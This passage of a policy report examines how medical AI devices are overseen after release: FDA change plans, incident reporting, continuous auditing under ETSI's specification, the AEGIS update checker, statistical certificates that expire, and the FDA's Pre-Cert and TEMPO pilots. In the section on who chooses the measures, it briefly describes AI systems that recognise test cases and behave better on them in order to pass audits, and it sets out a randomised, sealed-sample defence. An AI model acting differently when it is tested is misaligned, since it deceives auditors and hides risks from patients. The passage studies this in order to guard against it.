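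*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* covers the period up to April 2026 and lists 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. The 28 plans from 2024 and the 22 radiology plans from 2025 add up to 50, which is more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years, so these figures can't all be right if they count the same thing. Poor records may explain part of the discrepancy, since the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices disagreed for nine of the 34 devices.

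By any of these counts, most new AI devices have no plan. The share among all AI devices on the market is lower still, because many were authorised before plans existed. The FDA had authorised about 1,600 by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). The radiology figures do suggest that interest grew after the final guidance.

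Most of the planned changes in radiology involve retraining on new data, making a device work with more equipment, or improving the algorithm. The public summaries of these plans are often incomplete. Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements: the planned changes, the protocol, the impact assessment, and how users would hear about updates. They found that 90% of summaries listed the changes and 83% described the protocol, but only 72% included all four elements. Where a summary explained how the maker would inform users, the most common method was a change to the labelling or instructions. Only 33% of these plans used a notice in the program itself, where a busy doctor would be more likely to see it.

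The radiology review found no public summary that described continuous monitoring of performance or the amount of drift that would lead to retraining. The full plans may contain this information, because the FDA lets makers keep trade secrets out of public documents, and its list of what the summaries should cover includes planned changes, tests and notices to users, but not monitoring. So outsiders can't tell whether a maker would notice that its device needed an update. Congress has asked the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices after release.

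No study seems to have measured how often makers have used their plans, how many updates have failed their tests, or how much time the plans have saved. This would be hard to measure from public records, since makers document each update in their own files. An authorised plan shows that a maker has permission to update its device, but not whether it has done so.

The reasons for the low uptake are also unclear. Dabek and colleagues found that both experienced and inexperienced makers had obtained plans, and concluded that there must be barriers other than inexperience, which remain unidentified. The law firm Ropes & Gray points to the work of preparing a plan and doubts that a plan will always lead to faster updates. A maker has to design tests for changes that it may never make. If it expects to update the device only once, a single new application could be less work. Wu and colleagues describe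 a weak financial incentive to retrain, which would also reduce demand for plans.

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Regulators in several other countries have taken up the same idea. The FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles for change plans in 2023. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that these principles require a maker to define its planned changes clearly and be able to verify them. Leal and colleagues describe all three agencies as pioneers of such plans.

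Singapore introduced its Change Management Program in December 2024, the same month as the FDA's final guidance. The programme covers medical software, including software that uses machine learning. It is therefore broader than the FDA's AI guidance but narrower than section 515C, which also applies to devices without software. Leal and colleagues describe the aims of these programmes rather than their results, so the American figures remain the best available evidence on whether makers want such plans.

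### Does it matter that reviewers decide how flexible a plan is?

Freyer and colleagues object that a plan's flexibility depends on the regulator, and the FDA's guidance supports this objection. The FDA judges each plan individually and warns that a change it accepts for one device may be unsuitable for another. It encourages makers to discuss a plan with its staff before applying, but Ropes & Gray fears that separate discussions will produce inconsistent advice for different companies. A small company can't easily plan its development schedule around permission it may not get.

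Narrow limits arguably make it reasonable to skip the later review. With a new application, the FDA sees the test results before patients are exposed to the new version, whereas with a plan it sees only the test design, and the maker runs the test and decides whether the update has passed. This loss of oversight is acceptable only if the test can catch the ways in which the update might do harm. A reviewer can judge whether it does when the plan is to "retrain on scans from these scanners, with no loss on the old ones". That would be much harder if the plan were to "improve the model as needed", because nobody could say which tests would be enough.

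In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, a plan that required tests only on new data would have allowed all the retrained X-ray models that got worse at their original hospitals, and the FDA would not have seen the results. The content of a plan therefore matters more than whether a device has one.

A maker can also influence the limits by offering more evidence, because under the guidance more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. This favours large companies, which can afford bigger test sets, but evidence is a better basis for flexibility than a reviewer's general willingness to trust the maker.

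The FDA refused a petition to exempt computer-aided detection devices, which mark suspicious areas on medical images, from 510(k) review altogether. According to the radiology review, this confirms that the FDA prefers change plans for managing updates. An exemption would have saved makers more work than a change plan does, but it would have removed the initial review in which the FDA agrees the limits for later changes.

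The complaint about inconsistency is stronger than the one about narrowness. The FDA could address it without loosening any limits by publishing the kinds of change and pass marks it has accepted for each type of device. Makers would then know what to ask for, and doctors could see how much worse an update can be before the maker must withhold it.

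## Continuous auditing in place of a fixed certificate

After a reviewer approves a device and a plan for changing it, someone still has to check whether the device works two years later. Regulators have relied heavily on reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions to do this. Continuous auditing would instead measure a system repeatedly after release, each time updating its conformity status (whether it currently meets its requirements).

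### Why incident reports miss a gradual decline

The FDA collects incident reports in a public database called MAUDE. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports across 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports. They aren't necessarily the worst devices, because the database doesn't show how often people use each product, and the two makers may report problems more diligently.

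According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, only 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had any reported adverse event. The other devices may work well, or their failures may have gone unnoticed.

The existing reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need. All 943 omitted the event's location, 73% omitted whether a health professional had reported it, and 32% had no date. The database lists two deaths, both of people who used the glucose meter, but there is no sign that the meter caused either death.

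The main problem is the definition of a reportable event, which better record-keeping wouldn't solve. A maker must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would probably cause either if it happened again, and drift is none of these. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 have the disease. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease can still be healthy. The fault appears only when someone compares the whole group's predictions with its diagnoses. Similarly, if the clot detector's sensitivity falls from 92% to 86%, each extra missed clot looks like the misses already expected at 92%.

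Babic and colleagues propose that makers update the FDA every quarter if they have significantly changed the training data or if the conditions of use have changed. This would extend reporting to drift, but a maker that isn't measuring its device would have nothing to report. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that conditions can change without the maker knowing.

### From a legal requirement to a measurement

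In January 2026 ETSI, one of the three European standards organisations that the EU officially recognises, published *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems*, a technical specification that describes a method for making such measurements automatically. It isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act, and ETSI acknowledges that the Act doesn't explicitly require continuous assessment. For now, the method can supply evidence for an ordinary conformity assessment and for Article 72 monitoring, but it can't replace either.

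The idea is older in cloud computing, where researchers have tried to automate the certification of online services. *EMERALD* (2025) describes an earlier EU project that set up a common framework for continuous auditing but didn't work out how to combine evidence from the different layers of a service. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute that helped write the specification, makes the case for applying the idea to AI on its page *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*. Traditional audits typically take place every six to twelve months, and a system can change a lot in between.

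The maker first lists the requirements that apply to its system, including those from laws, standards and customers. To make each requirement measurable by software, it identifies the relevant quality (such as accuracy or privacy) and what could go wrong, then chooses a metric, a pass mark, a test method and a testing schedule. It writes all this in a machine-readable file that configures the automated tests. Interested parties, such as an auditor, review and approve the file before testing starts. They review it again only after a significant change to the system, its data or its requirements.

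After that, software collects evidence such as logs, data samples and test results. It compares the results with the pass marks, reports any failures and updates the conformity status. If the system fails, the maker corrects it, and the next round of tests shows whether the correction worked. A round can start on a schedule, after a warning sign such as drift, or when the maker deploys a new model. ETSI doesn't clearly require the new model to pass before people start using it.

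ETSI illustrates the process with an imaginary program that forecasts sales for an online shop. The maker is worried about data drift, so every day it calculates the population stability index, which compares the program's current inputs with those in its training data. The maker sorts the inputs into groups. For each group, it subtracts the old share from the new share and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. The index is the sum over all groups. If the groups are small and large orders, and small orders rise from half of the total to three quarters, the index is 0.25 × ln(1.5) + (−0.25) × ln(0.5), or about 0.27.

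In ETSI's example, the index reaches 0.27, above the limit of 0.20. The software changes the program's status to "non-conformant (temporary)" and records a plan to retrain it within eight days. ETSI doesn't say whether the shop should keep using the forecasts in the meantime. A change of status therefore counts as real-time supervision only if someone has the power and the duty to act on it.

### Who runs the tests and who judges them

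The maker defines the scope, chooses the metrics, builds the testing system and oversees the tests, even when an outside organisation judges the results. In self-assessment, the maker also reviews the results and records its own status. In third-party assessment, an independent body judges the evidence the maker provides and can also check the maker's choice of metrics. In certification, an accredited certification body decides whether to issue or revoke a certificate.

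ETSI suggests that certification could become largely automatic. The certification body's computers would read the maker's evidence through a secure connection and renew or revoke a "living certificate" according to the latest results. The maker would be responsible for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying the decision rules correctly. The certificate could be updated sooner than under an annual audit, but an auditor who receives only the maker's measurements would miss any problem those measurements don't cover.

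Some tools make the evidence harder to alter. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes one that runs alongside the training code and records the software, the hardware and digital fingerprints of the data and the finished model. An auditor can use the data's fingerprint to confirm which data the maker used, but not whether the labels were correct.

Continuous auditing could also help companies that build products on other companies' models. Under ETSI's specification, a company can automatically check the conformity status of another supplier's component as part of its own tests. A hiring-tool vendor could learn this way that its underlying model had changed or failed a test, provided the model's supplier supported these checks.

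ETSI's two worked examples use invented companies, and nobody seems to have published results from real use of the specification.

### AEGIS: separate decisions on the new version and the old one

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) built and tested AEGIS, software that decides what should happen to each new version of a medical AI model when its maker retrains it. AEGIS also checks the version already in use and raises an alarm if that version appears unsafe. Because the alarm concerns only the version in use, AEGIS can raise it and approve an update at the same time. The hospital then has a reason to install the update sooner.

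The main experiment used a model that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive-care patients. The team had records from 20,336 patients at one hospital and set aside 4,067 of them as a fixed test set. They used each new batch of patients to test the model under current conditions and also added it to the training data. AEGIS checked the following rules in order and stopped at the first that applied.

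| Decision on the new version | Rule in the sepsis experiment |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the first approved version's 0.723 |
| Conditional approval, with extra monitoring | Drift score between 0.30 and 0.70, or a concern about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above |

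The drift score is the share of 34 inputs, such as temperature and blood pressure, whose values in the new batch differ significantly from those of earlier patients. The alarm sounds if the version in use has a sensitivity below 0.65 on the new batch, if it does worse there than on the fixed test set by more than a margin of 0.02 to 0.03, or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. The 0.65 limit comes from published reviews of standard sepsis warning scores, but Afdideh and colleagues describe all the thresholds as illustrative.

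| Version | New data | Sensitivity | Drift score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial model | 0.723 | 0.000 | Approve |
| 1–5 | More patients from the same hospital | 0.742–0.753 | 0.000 | Approve |
| 6 | Half the patients from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.412 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Patients from the first hospital, with batch 6 still in the training data | 0.702 | 0.000 | Clinical review |
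| 8 | 100 patients with grossly distorted inputs | 0.697 | 1.000 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Patients from the first hospital | 0.824 | 0.029 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 cases with added noise and many wrong labels | 0.428 | 1.000 | Reject, with alarm |

The team designed batches 6 to 10 to produce each of these outputs. The results therefore show that the software can reach every decision, but not that it would detect unplanned problems in a hospital.

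AEGIS's approval of version 8 is puzzling because that version had lower sensitivity than version 7, which AEGIS sent to clinical review. Both sensitivities were more than 0.015 below 0.723. Afdideh and colleagues attribute the approval to a "gold-standard deferral" linked to the alarm, which apparently suspends the comparison with the first approved version. The main decision rules don't mention this exception, but an auditor would need to know about it because it let through a version that was worse than one AEGIS had held back.

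### Detecting a change of hospital

A separate test used real rather than engineered differences between two hospitals. The team drew batches of various sizes from each hospital and compared them with a reference group from the first hospital. They repeated this 100 times per hospital for each batch size and counted how often the drift score reached 0.30, the level that triggers extra monitoring.

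With 100 patients or fewer, the score never reached 0.30, even when every patient came from the second hospital. It reached 0.30 11% of the time with 200 patients and every time with 500 or more. A unit that admits 50 patients a week would therefore need about ten weeks of data to detect drift reliably. There were no false alarms, although 100 batches are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent. The score never reached 0.90, so drift alone wouldn't have set off the alarm, even after a complete change of hospital.

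The score depends on batch size because it counts statistically significant differences, which are easier to detect with more patients. The average score for the second hospital rose from 0.15 with 100 patients to 0.54 with 1,000, although the hospitals were equally different in both cases. A lower threshold would have worked for smaller batches. With 100 patients, the score separated the two hospitals perfectly, since the average for the first was only 0.001. A maker that uses such a score should set its threshold for the batch size it expects.

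The drift score detects data drift but not concept drift. If doctors adopted a new definition of sepsis, patients' temperatures and blood pressures would not change, so the score would stay at zero while the model's answers became wrong. The alarm's accuracy checks might catch this, but only after someone had labelled the new cases under the new definition. The inputs can also change a lot without making the model less accurate.

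Afdideh and colleagues also ran AEGIS on a model that outlines brain tumours on scans. AEGIS rejected any version that scored lower than the last approved one on overlap with experts' outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. After the team added a different kind of scan, taken before surgery, AEGIS rejected five versions in a row. The last approved version had scored 0.742, and the rejected ones scored between 0.698 and 0.723.

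Allowing a loss of 0.019 per update would have reversed all five rejections and let the score fall by 0.044 in total. The FDA also asks for a comparison with the original device, which can catch small losses that add up.

### Conformity as a failure rate that expires

AEGIS compares most of its results directly with fixed limits. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a more statistical approach, in which a certificate states a system's failure rate, the conditions it applies to, the confidence in it and how long it remains valid. The proposal has eight parts, shown here with invented values for the clot detector.

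| Symbol | Meaning | Clot detector |
|---|---|---|
| a | The exact configuration, including model version and settings | Version 3 |
| q̂ | The declared mix of conditions | 80% old scanners, 20% new |
| τ | The limit that the failure rate must stay below | 5% of scans |
| α | The highest accepted chance of certifying a system at or above that limit | 2.5% |
| β | The highest accepted chance of a false alarm in monitoring | 5% |
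| H | The number of cases after which the certificate expires | 20,000 scans |
| π_f | The fallback if the certificate lapses | Radiologists read alone |
| Π | The permitted rules for when the system acts | Only on chest CT scans |

Suppose the detector fails on 1% of scans from old scanners and 6% of scans from new ones. Its overall failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6%, or 2%. The auditor, who doesn't know these rates, tests the detector on 400 scans drawn in the declared proportions. With these limits, the detector passes if it fails on 11 or fewer.

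If the detector fails on nine scans, the observed failure rate is 2.25%, and the auditor can be 97.5% confident that the true rate is below about 4.2%. If it fails on 12, the observed rate is only 3%, but the upper limit rises to about 5.2%, so the auditor can't certify it. A detector with a true failure rate of 2% would pass about 89% of the time.

Now suppose the hospitals replace most of their equipment, so that 90% of scans come from new scanners. The failure rate becomes 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 6%, or 5.5%. The detector is unchanged, but its certificate no longer describes the conditions in which it works. Under the proposal, the hospitals would have to switch to the fallback once monitoring raised an alarm, or at the latest after 20,000 scans unless the detector had passed a new audit.

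Monitoring may take a long time to detect smaller changes. In a simulation by deVadoss, a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 20% set off the alarm after an average of 55 cases. A rise to 8% set it off within the next 1,000 cases only 45% of the time. An expiry date limits how long such a rise can go undetected.

deVadoss contrasts this with conformity assessment under the AI Act, which is described as having no expiry. That is true of a maker's own declaration, but a notified body's certificate does expire. The clearer difference is that neither document has to include a failure rate or a confidence level.

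The proposal might not reduce the number of assessments. deVadoss treats any change to the configuration as a substantial modification that ends the certificate. Correcting the code that loads very large scans would therefore require a new audit, whereas under the AI Act it would probably count as maintenance. Each audit might be quicker than a full conformity assessment, but a maker that updates its system often would need many.

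Frequent audits also give an unacceptable system more chances to pass by luck. An error budget limits the risk of wrong certificates across all of a maker's audits. deVadoss simulated three ways to manage this budget over 24 successive audits. On average, 70% of the versions were acceptable, with a failure rate of 2%, and the others had a failure rate exactly at the 5% limit.

| How much error each audit may use | Acceptable versions certified | Runs with at least one wrong certificate | Approximate share of certificates that were wrong |
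|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much as the previous audit | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| The same 5% each time | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |
| An amount that shrinks after failures and grows after passes | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |

Halving the allowance prevented nearly all wrong certificates but eventually made it almost impossible for a good system to pass. deVadoss argues for considering the third method, alpha-investing, because it guarantees a limit on what is roughly the share of wrong certificates. In this simulation, however, repeating the 5% test did slightly better on all three measures. Alpha-investing's advantage is that its guarantee would still hold if many more of the versions were bad.

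All the evidence for the proposal comes from such simulations, and deVadoss did not test any real AI system.

### Who chooses the measures?

A maker that chooses its own metrics and pass marks can make its system easier to certify. ETSI requires the maker to justify each pass mark by the system's intended use, but the assessment leaves out any risk the maker accepts instead of reducing. In ETSI's second example, the engineering team set its own limit for a customer-support program, which may reveal personal data in up to 0.5% of its outputs and log entries. A program that leaked personal data in 50 of 10,000 outputs would still be rated "conformant".

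Harmonised standards could supply common metrics and limits, but most of those for the AI Act are unfinished. Until they are ready, an outside reviewer should approve the metrics and limits before the first test, as the FDA approves a change plan before the changes are made. With continuous auditing, this early review of the tests would replace repeated reviews of the product.

The maker can also influence the result by choosing the test cases. In deVadoss's scheme, it could declare that most scans come from the old scanners, on which the detector does well. In the simulations, systems that failed too often gained a certificate 46% of the time when their makers could shift the declared mix freely, compared with 0.2% when they declared it honestly. A sufficiently heavy penalty for misstating the mix brought the rate back to 0.2%, but imposing that penalty requires someone other than the maker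 to see the real mix of cases.

Some AI systems may also behave better when they recognise a test. deVadoss calculates that a system with a true failure rate of 6% would pass 74% of the time if it recognised every test case and made 60% fewer errors on those cases. Under the proposed defence, the auditor chooses real cases at random, seals a record of the choice before the system sees them, and reveals it only afterwards, so the system cannot know which cases count.

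### Where the correct answers come from

Software can measure changes in inputs by itself, but it needs the correct answers to measure accuracy. AEGIS assumes that experts have labelled each new batch with high confidence. For the clot detector, a radiologist would have to read the scans independently, including those the program did not flag. If the hospital follows up only flagged scans, it will learn about false alarms but not about most missed clots. Continuous auditing therefore requires regular expert work, even if software does everything else.

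Automated checking can introduce errors. The support program's leak rate counts only the personal data that a scanner detects, and the scanner uses AI to recognise names. If it misses half the leaks, a true rate of 0.6% appears as 0.3% and passes. ETSI requires makers to assess the uncertainty of AI in their testing tools, which will matter more as such tools spread. The committee behind this requirement also plans future work on ETSI's use of AI to write tests, run them and report the results.

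An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. deVadoss considers a system that fails 15% of the time for 1% of its users and 2% of the time for everyone else. Its overall failure rate is 2.13%, so it would pass a 400-case audit about 85% of the time. Only about four of those cases would come from the small group, far too few to reveal the problem. If cases are drawn in proportion to use, checking that group reliably would take about 31,200 of them. A maker that can't collect so many could include a larger share of cases from the group, or state on the certificate that it covers only the average user.

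## The FDA's Pre-Cert and TEMPO pilots

Change plans and continuous audits both build on an assessment before a product's release. The FDA has set up two pilots to test whether something else could replace some or all of that assessment. In Pre-Cert, which ran from 2017 to 2022, it assessed software developers, hoping to review less about each product. TEMPO, announced in December 2025, lets selected makers offer certain unauthorised devices to patients while collecting data on how well the devices work.

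### Assessing the developer instead of the product

The FDA launched the Pre-Cert pilot in July 2017 and explained why in its closing report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022). Any application for a software device includes a description of how the company writes, tests and maintains its code. A company often uses the same methods for all its products, so the FDA reads much the same material each time. If it could check the company's methods once and then monitor them, it could review each product more quickly.

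Under the plan described in FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, the FDA would first carry out an "excellence appraisal" of the company. It would then decide whether each new product needed review before release and, if so, carry out a shorter one. After release, data from real use would show whether the product was still safe and effective. A precertified maker of the clot detector wouldn't have to explain again how it keeps track of versions of its code, and the reviewer could concentrate on how well the program finds clots.

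In the trial appraisals, FDA staff talked to the companies' engineers, clinical specialists and customer-service teams and looked at the figures these teams used to manage their work. They gathered 250 such measures from the companies and other sources. Most fell into nine groups, including complaints, defects, rollbacks (returns to an earlier version) and regression testing (repeating old tests to check that a change hasn't broken anything). The staff learned more from the figures than from written procedures alone. Some companies could show only that they followed their procedures, while more mature ones could give examples of measurements that had led them to improve a device.

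Only nine companies took part in the Pre-Cert pilot, because a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office to ask ten or more the same questions. FDA staff first took applications the agency had already reviewed and replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. A short statement that the company was precertified could work if reviewers simply accepted it, as could a full report to study alongside the device, but medium-length summaries raised more questions than they answered.

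FDA staff then worked with volunteers who were submitting new devices. The staff planned to compare their ordinary decision on each device with the one they would have reached from a "mock" Pre-Cert application. Every device still went through ordinary review, so no product reached patients based on an appraisal alone. The FDA decided that this was not the best way to test the idea, and its closing report contains no count of how often the two decisions agreed.

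### Why Pre-Cert ended

The FDA closed the Pre-Cert pilot in September 2022 because it had concluded that it couldn't run the programme under existing law. It had limited the formal tests to the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the market, and the nine companies in the pilot produced few of those. A De Novo authorisation also creates rules for every later device of the same kind, so a competitor whose methods nobody had appraised could have used rules written for a precertified company's product. The agency also couldn't make participants supply more information than the law already required. At least one expert had warned early on that the FDA lacked the authority to run the programme, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

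Pre-Cert also had problems that new legislation would not have solved. The early appraisals had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support decisions about devices. The FDA also found that an appraisal could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk devices. It needed more work even to identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

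This finding matters more than the legal one because changing the law wouldn't alter it. An appraisal can establish whether a company repeats old tests after retraining a model, as a good developer does, but not whether a particular retrained model has become worse at its original hospital, as the X-ray models in the experiment by Wu and colleagues did. The FDA suggested that in a future system, appraisals could shorten reviews by letting reviewers concentrate on clinical performance, cybersecurity and other device-specific matters. Three months later, Congress gave the agency a narrower power, to approve change plans for individual devices.

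### How TEMPO works

TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) operates only within ACCESS, a ten-year experiment in how Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for older people, pays for the care of chronic conditions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explains the experiment in *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*. Medicare normally pays for particular services or devices, but under ACCESS it makes recurring payments to a provider for managing a patient's condition. Full payment depends on results, such as lowering blood pressure by 10 mmHg. The first providers started in July 2026.

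A maker whose device lacks authorisation can ask the FDA for enforcement discretion, meaning a decision not to enforce a requirement that still applies in law. *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (FDA, 2025) gives examples of such requirements, including authorisation, the rules for devices still under investigation, and the rules on informed consent and ethics boards in research. Because the FDA already uses enforcement discretion elsewhere, it could start TEMPO without the new legislation that Pre-Cert needed.

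The FDA accepts only makers based in the United States, so that it can inspect them and see their records. The device must support outpatient treatment under a clinician's supervision and must not pose a potential for serious risk to patients. It must also be for one of four groups of conditions:

- early risk factors such as high blood pressure, obesity and prediabetes
- diabetes, chronic kidney disease and artery disease
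- chronic pain in muscles, bones or joints
- depression and anxiety

The FDA expects to choose up to about ten makers in each group. A maker first sends a short statement of interest. The FDA then asks some candidates for evidence that their device is adequately safe and works as designed, and for reasons to expect it will help patients. It also suggests that they submit a plan for reducing risks and collecting data, performance goals with a statistical method, a timetable for seeking authorisation, and a schedule of interim reports, such as one every six months.

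In TEMPO, the FDA looks at the company much less closely than it did in Pre-Cert. According to its page *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the FDA doesn't intend to request detailed documents about a manufacturer's quality system when choosing participants. It generally expects participants to have a quality system that meets its rules, but a manufacturer can also ask it not to enforce some of those rules.

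The exemption applies only within ACCESS, so a maker generally still needs authorisation to offer the device for the same purpose elsewhere. The FDA expects every participant to apply for authorisation eventually, using data from the pilot, but it may ask for more evidence and doesn't promise a favourable decision. Hogan Lovells, in *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*, points out that the agency hasn't specified how long a device can stay in the pilot or what will happen if its data are poor. The notice also contains no rule on updates, so it isn't clear whether a maker must ask the FDA before retraining its model during the pilot.

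### What patients learn about the device

A provider that uses a TEMPO device must obtain what CMS calls "enhanced consent", which includes telling patients that the device is in an FDA pilot and that certain data will go to the FDA. CMS's optional model wording in *Beneficiary Notices* adds the most important fact, that the FDA has not yet evaluated the device's effectiveness for this use. Providers can treat a patient's acceptance of terms and conditions as consent, and many people accept such terms without reading them.

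An ethics board must normally check a clinical trial of a device, including the consent form, before anyone takes part. The FDA may decide not to enforce that requirement for a TEMPO device. Patients can refuse to join without losing any Medicare benefits, and under the model wording they can leave the provider's programme from 90 days after joining.

### Dexcom and the later participants

On 22 July 2026 the FDA named Dexcom, a maker of glucose monitors, as TEMPO's first participant. Dexcom's Glucose Health Program uses AI to combine glucose readings with data on diet, sleep and exercise, according to pharmaphorum's *Dexcom is first to join FDA/CMS health tech pilot*. The program gives patients and their clinicians tailored guidance and is meant to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. It may also help people with prediabetes lower their HbA1c, a blood measure that reflects average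 sugar levels over about three months.

The FDA states in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (FDA, 2026) that it has not evaluated whether the program is effective for these uses. Its public list shows each device's intended use and contraindications (when people should not use it), but not the safety evidence, performance goals or data collection plan, so outsiders can't tell what result the maker has promised to achieve.

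Dexcom was the only company on the list in July. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reported in September that Cadence, Limbic and SonderMind were joining too. The article gives no source for these additions, so they are less certain than Dexcom's selection. If the article is right that the pilot is a route for generative AI, a generative AI device could reach Medicare patients before the FDA has authorised any. The Congressional Research Service had found no authorised generative AI device as of June.

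Neither the FDA nor Dexcom appears to have published any results. If Dexcom reports every six months, its first report would be due no earlier than early 2027, and the FDA hasn't promised to make these reports public. CMS will extend ACCESS to more conditions in 2027, including the lung disease COPD and substance use disorder, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*, but TEMPO's notice covers only the original four groups.

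### What authorisation catches and misses

Skipping authorisation removes an outside check on the maker's claims, but that check is often weaker than patients may assume. The 510(k) route, for instance, doesn't require proof that a device improves patients' health. The count in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* suggests that such testing is rare.

Authorised devices can also have faults that emerge soon after release. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. A recall can mean correcting a device as well as removing it. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Of these, 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement.

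Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) happened within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This is a share of recall events, not of devices, and it looks larger because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. Lee and colleagues allowed for this and estimated that about 3.4% of devices had a first recall within a year, another 3.1% over the next two years, and another 1.7% over the two years after that. The risk was therefore highest early on, but most devices had no recall.

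Recalls were more common among devices whose public FDA summaries reported no clinical validation, meaning neither a test on existing patient data nor a prospective trial. These devices had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with those from private companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press for faster launches, but they didn't test this explanation.

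The missing validation may not have caused the recalls. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for whether a device included hardware, which can fail in ways that software can't. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accounted for hardware in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled.

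| Clinical performance study | Devices | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

In these raw figures, the recall rate was three times as high without a study as with one. The gap was much smaller after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. The gap shrank partly because their statistical method is designed to pull weak effects towards zero. Hardware was more clearly associated with recalls, which affected 12.1% of devices that combined software and hardware and 2.1% of standalone software.

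Both studies show that authorisation lets some faulty devices through, and they give some reason to think that devices with little clinical evidence are more likely to be faulty. They can't show how many faults the FDA's reviewers caught, because devices the agency rejected never appear in a recall database. The recall figures therefore support asking for better evidence before release, but give little support for dropping the review.

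### What data from real use can show

Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, argues that the right technology at the right time can be "life-changing" for people with chronic conditions. She expects TEMPO to produce the evidence needed to ensure that these devices work for patients. Some faults emerge only in use. Of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 12 had reports of problems with how people used them, the most common category. A maker that follows the FDA's suggestions will also measure patient outcomes against goals set in advance, which few makers of cleared AI devices have done.

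The gain in access may be smaller than Tarver hopes. Morgan Lewis, in *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025), argues that authorisation was never the main barrier. Many digital health tools fall outside FDA regulation, and many authorised ones have struggled to get insurance coverage. ACCESS addresses the payment problem with or without TEMPO. For Morgan Lewis, one of TEMPO's more significant benefits is that some companies may be able to charge for a device still under investigation.

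The FDA may also be unable to tell from the data whether a device works. Suppose 45% of the people with prediabetes who use Dexcom's program meet the target for HbA1c. Some would have met it anyway, because people often seek help when their readings are unusually high. To help account for this, CMS randomly assigns a small share of applicants to a control group that can't join ACCESS for 12 months. If 35% of the control group met the target, ACCESS would have made a difference of ten percentage points. But ACCESS providers can also offer coaching and change patients' medicines, so nobody could tell how much of the difference came from Dexcom's program. To find out, the FDA would need to compare similar ACCESS patients who did and didn't use the program.

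Dexcom's screening function should be easier to check. Providers have to report HbA1c for patients in both groups the program covers, and doctors already use that test to diagnose diabetes. Comparing the HbA1c results with the screening results would reveal people whom the function had wrongly cleared.

Rare harms are much harder to find. If 300 patients use a device and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Paying for results wouldn't necessarily expose such harms, because CMS measures the overall share of a provider's patients who meet their targets, which can be high even if a few patients get worse. According to Yesil Science, critics also worry that the companies largely define their own safety boundaries and contraindications.

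Patients therefore bear much of the uncertainty, and some will also pay part of the cost, because each provider decides whether to collect the patient's share. The FDA limits the possible harm by restricting the pilot to lower-risk devices used under a clinician's supervision. This makes TEMPO easier to defend for guidance on diet and exercise than it would be for the clot detector, where one missed clot could be fatal.

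Lee and colleagues suggest that ordinary clearances should lapse after a set time unless the maker has supplied confirmatory data. The FDA could take a similar approach in TEMPO by publishing an end date and the performance goals for each device. Patients and doctors would then know how long a device could stay in use without authorisation, and what result would count as a failure.

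## Utah's agreement on AI prescription renewals

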